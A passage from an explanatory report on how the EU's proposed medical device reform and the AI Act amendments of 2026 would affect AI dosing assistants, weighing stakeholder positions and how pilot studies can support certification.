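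The general amendments to the AI Act, which Parliament was already working on, moved faster than this plan. On 26 March 2026 Parliament adopted a position that would have abolished Section A and moved everything on it to Section B, according to the Portuguese technology institute IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*. Negotiations with the member states failed on 28 April but produced a compromise on 6 May, which became law in July and left the MDR on Section A. MedTech Europe (2026) regretted that the move was left out and pointed to the device reform as the next opportunity.

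Parliament's health committee voted on that reform on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* describes the committee's text as largely the Commission's proposal. The TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing organisations, complained the same day about exemptions from the AI Act, which suggests that the committee kept the move to Section B. The full Parliament is due to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). As of 5 December, it had not yet voted and the member states had not adopted a common position. After both steps, the two institutions have to negotiate a final text. Anyone planning a product today has to assume that the AI Act's duties will apply to devices from August 2028.

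### What the device reform would change

The reform would touch the ward-round assistant in several places, and the move to Section B may not be the most important.

Under the proposal, the Commission could set specific AI requirements for devices, "taking into account" the AI Act's rules on matters such as data, logs, accuracy and human oversight. *Proposed amendments to the Commission’s Proposal for a targeted revision* (2026), from the Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME), which represents national medical associations, reprints the proposed text. The quoted passage refers only to requirements for the AI system itself. Hospitals' duties, such as assigning oversight to competent staff and keeping logs, are set out elsewhere in the AI Act and would no longer apply to devices unless the new rules restored them.

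Although the move is meant to help manufacturers, it could also stop them from using AI Act sandboxes and real-world testing for a while, unless the final text deals with this. Under the AI Act as the EU adopted it in 2024, products listed in Section B can use an AI Act sandbox only once their own sector's law contains AI requirements. The extension of real-world testing to devices in July 2026 also depends on the MDR being listed in Section A.

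**Risk classes.** The Commission wants more software to fall into lower classes, according to TMF (2026), a German association for medical research networks. For many products this would matter more than the move between the lists. Software that dropped into class I would not need review by a notified body and, unless Annex III lists its use, would not have to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties. An assistant that suggests doses of blood thinners should stay above class I under any sensible wording, but it might drop from class IIb to IIa, where the notified body looks only at a sample of products.

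The reform would simplify the rules for devices that hospitals build themselves. The BioMed Alliance (2026), which speaks for European medical societies, wants less paperwork for hospitals and safe ways for them to share these devices. MedTech Europe wants the certified product to remain the standard wherever one exists for the same purpose. It has an obvious commercial interest in this, but there is also a real safety argument. The exemption for in-house devices is tolerable because each hospital is responsible for its own patients and knows its own system. If a hospital could pass its assistant to ten others, those hospitals would use software that neither a notified body nor their own engineers had examined.

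**Sandboxes and special routes.** Device law would get its own regulatory sandboxes, along with adapted certification for "breakthrough" devices and devices for rare conditions. MedTech Europe argues that products for small groups of patients struggle to meet normal evidence requirements because there are too few people to study. That is true of a heart valve for newborns, but not of the ward-round assistant, since any large hospital would have thousands of suitable patients.

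Under the reform, certificates would no longer expire after five years, and periodic checks would replace recertification. Manufacturers would also get clearer rules on which changes they can make without prior notice, which is the most practical part of the reform for a language model. The AI Act already exempts changes from a new assessment if the manufacturer planned them and the original assessment covered them, but Carra and colleagues doubt that this can work for language models, because retraining usually brings in new, larger datasets. A manufacturer could plan how to test the next model, but it cannot describe in advance how that model will behave.

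The Commission expects the whole package to save €3.3 billion a year, €2.4 billion of it in administrative costs, according to a summary by the European Parliament. The estimate covers all devices and diagnostic tests, not only AI.

### The case for one set of rules, and the replies

MedTech Europe argues that two parallel laws create overlaps and contradictions without making anyone safer. It wants a single assessment and a single authority that receives all incident reports, because AI devices often work together with other devices. Its model is aviation, where the safety agency builds AI requirements into its existing system. Its *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* defends Parliament's March 2026 position on the ground that Parliament had not deleted or weakened the high-risk requirements.

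CPME asks the legislators to delete the move. It says the change would stop important safeguards from applying, including human oversight and the management of AI-specific risks such as bias and drift. It adds that the AI Act already lets manufacturers combine the two sets of paperwork, that official guidance on doing so exists, and that the law should stay stable. The July 2026 amendments strengthen CPME's case because they require the Commission to adopt limits on duplicate duties by August 2027. If the Commission does this well, it may largely resolve the industry's complaint about overlap without moving devices.

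The German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer, 2026) rejects the phrase "taking into account" in the Commission's draft because that wording also permits lower requirements. It wants the law to explicitly name human oversight and hospitals' duties. If the legislators insist on the move, it should take effect only once the replacement rules for AI devices are in force.

This condition seems the best way through the dispute. MedTech Europe itself asks for a deadline for adding the AI requirements to device law, so both sides accept that the new rules have to exist. They disagree about what applies until then. If the replacement rules come first, manufacturers still get their single procedure, and patients never face a period when neither law requires manufacturers to check their data for bias. The drawback is that manufacturers may have to prepare for the AI Act's version and then switch.

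The testing organisations attack the reform more broadly. TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, a press release from September 2026, warns against taking devices out of the AI Act alongside the device reform. In July, its *Medizinprodukte* criticised plans to largely abolish unannounced audits. Several TÜV companies are notified bodies and earn money from audits. But scheduled audits have failed before. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years and hid it from auditors who had told it when they were coming. Unannounced audits reveal less at a software company, since most of what an auditor needs is in version histories and complaint files. Losing unannounced audits would matter less for the assistant than losing an outside review of its test data.

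Vera Lúcia Raposo, a law professor, criticises the AI Act from the other side, arguing that it overregulates and asks too much of high-risk systems. She considers the July amendments "more cosmetic than real" because they only delayed the requirements (Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*). She is right that the delay does not remove them. A manufacturer that could not meet the data requirements for a bought-in language model in 2026 will have the same trouble in 2028, unless the model's supplier discloses more. But that is also a reason to keep the requirement, because a manufacturer that knows nothing about how its model was made can find its faults only by testing.

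Gilbert and his colleagues accepted in Nature Medicine in 2025 that device law fits some systems badly because it assumes narrow products with a fixed purpose. They wrote that AI agents, which choose their own steps, will need new and more adaptable routes to approval. This is a better argument for reform than the general one about regulatory burden, but it gives little reason to loosen the rules for the ward-round assistant, whose purpose is narrow enough for the existing route.

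CPME also opposes the Commission's proposal to make it easier for manufacturers of high-risk devices to rely on another company's data for an equivalent device. It cites a study in which high-risk devices from the EU's flexible approval routes were 2.9 times as likely to have safety alerts and recalls as similar American ones. The study, published in the BMJ in 2016, covers devices approved before the MDR, so it is stronger evidence against the old rules than against the new proposal. The objection is still sound for language models. Two assistants with the same purpose but different underlying models can make quite different mistakes, so one company's trial is weak evidence about the other's product.

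### Can a pilot lead to a certificate?

For a team with a finished pilot, the dispute about the AI Act obscures the more practical question of whether a notified body will accept its results. The MDR sets no minimum number of patients. The manufacturer has to specify and justify how much clinical evidence its device needs, and the notified body decides whether it agrees. Each kind of test can provide part of that evidence.

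| Test of the assistant | What it can support | What a notified body may still ask |
|---|---|---|
| Past records | The software reads its input correctly and suggests doses that experts accept | Does this hold for today's patients and in other hospitals? |
| Simulated round | Doctors understand the screen and catch a measured share of planted errors | What happens with real patients and real workloads? |
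| Silent trial | The suggestions are correct for current patients | Do doctors act on them sensibly? |
| Supervised live pilot, run for certification | Doctors use the suggestions well under supervision | Is it safe without the pharmacist, and for patients the pilot left out? |

A simulated round counts least as clinical evidence because it involves no patients, but it belongs in the file on risks from user error. MedTech Europe welcomes the reform's wider acceptance of non-clinical evidence, including modelling and simulation. A computer model of metal fatigue in an implant relies on well-understood physics, but there is no comparable basis for modelling how people respond to AI advice. In the Oxford chatbot study, the simulated users did better than the real ones. Notified bodies should therefore be slower to accept evidence from simulated users than from models of metal fatigue.

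Past practice suggests that notified bodies have often accepted modest evidence. Most of van Leeuwen's 100 products got their marking under the laxer rules before the MDR. Few studies of the approved eye-imaging devices that Ong and colleagues reviewed let the software's output affect care. A team that has run a silent trial and a proper live pilot may therefore know more about its assistant than many manufacturers of certified products have published about theirs. Outsiders cannot check how much evidence was enough, because the MDR requires a public summary of the clinical evidence only for implants and class III devices. Extending that requirement to clinical AI in class II would be a small reform, and it would let hospitals see which pilot supported a certificate.

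A small pilot does not have to prove that harm is rare before a dosing tool can be certified, because the MDR lets the notified body restrict the certificate to certain patients or users, or require specific studies after certification. No notified body should accept 200 harm-free uses as sufficient evidence on their own. The dosing assistant could first be certified only for general wards where a pharmacist reviews every accepted suggestion, excluding patients on dialysis, and the manufacturer could be required to count near misses across the first ten hospitals. The manufacturer could then apply to widen the intended purpose, using data that no pilot could have supplied.

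Whether a pilot can support certification depends largely on what the team settled beforehand. If the team ran the pilot under the lighter rules for studies not aimed at certification, changed the language model halfway through, or tested the assistant only on cardiology patients but claimed it was intended for all wards, the notified body has good reason to ask for another study. Notified bodies may not act as consultants, but since 2022 the MDCG has encouraged them to hold structured talks with manufacturers before an application, where a manufacturer can ask how the body will judge its evidence.

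The reform would let manufacturers of all class IIb devices, probably including the ward-round assistant, consult the EU's expert panels about their plans for clinical studies. Today only manufacturers of class III devices and a few in class IIb may do so. The notified body would have to give the panel's advice due consideration, and a manufacturer that ignored it would have to explain why. Early advice would be useful because a team could learn before enrolling its first patient that two consultants and six weeks will not be enough.

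Before a pilot starts, the team can write down which results would lead it to apply for certification, return to the laboratory, or give up. Without such a plan, pilots tend to lead to more pilots. The AI Clinician, for example, has gone through several kinds of test, and the status of its planned bedside study is unknown. A pilot can also turn into permanent use without a certificate, as the one in Bonn did after a week.
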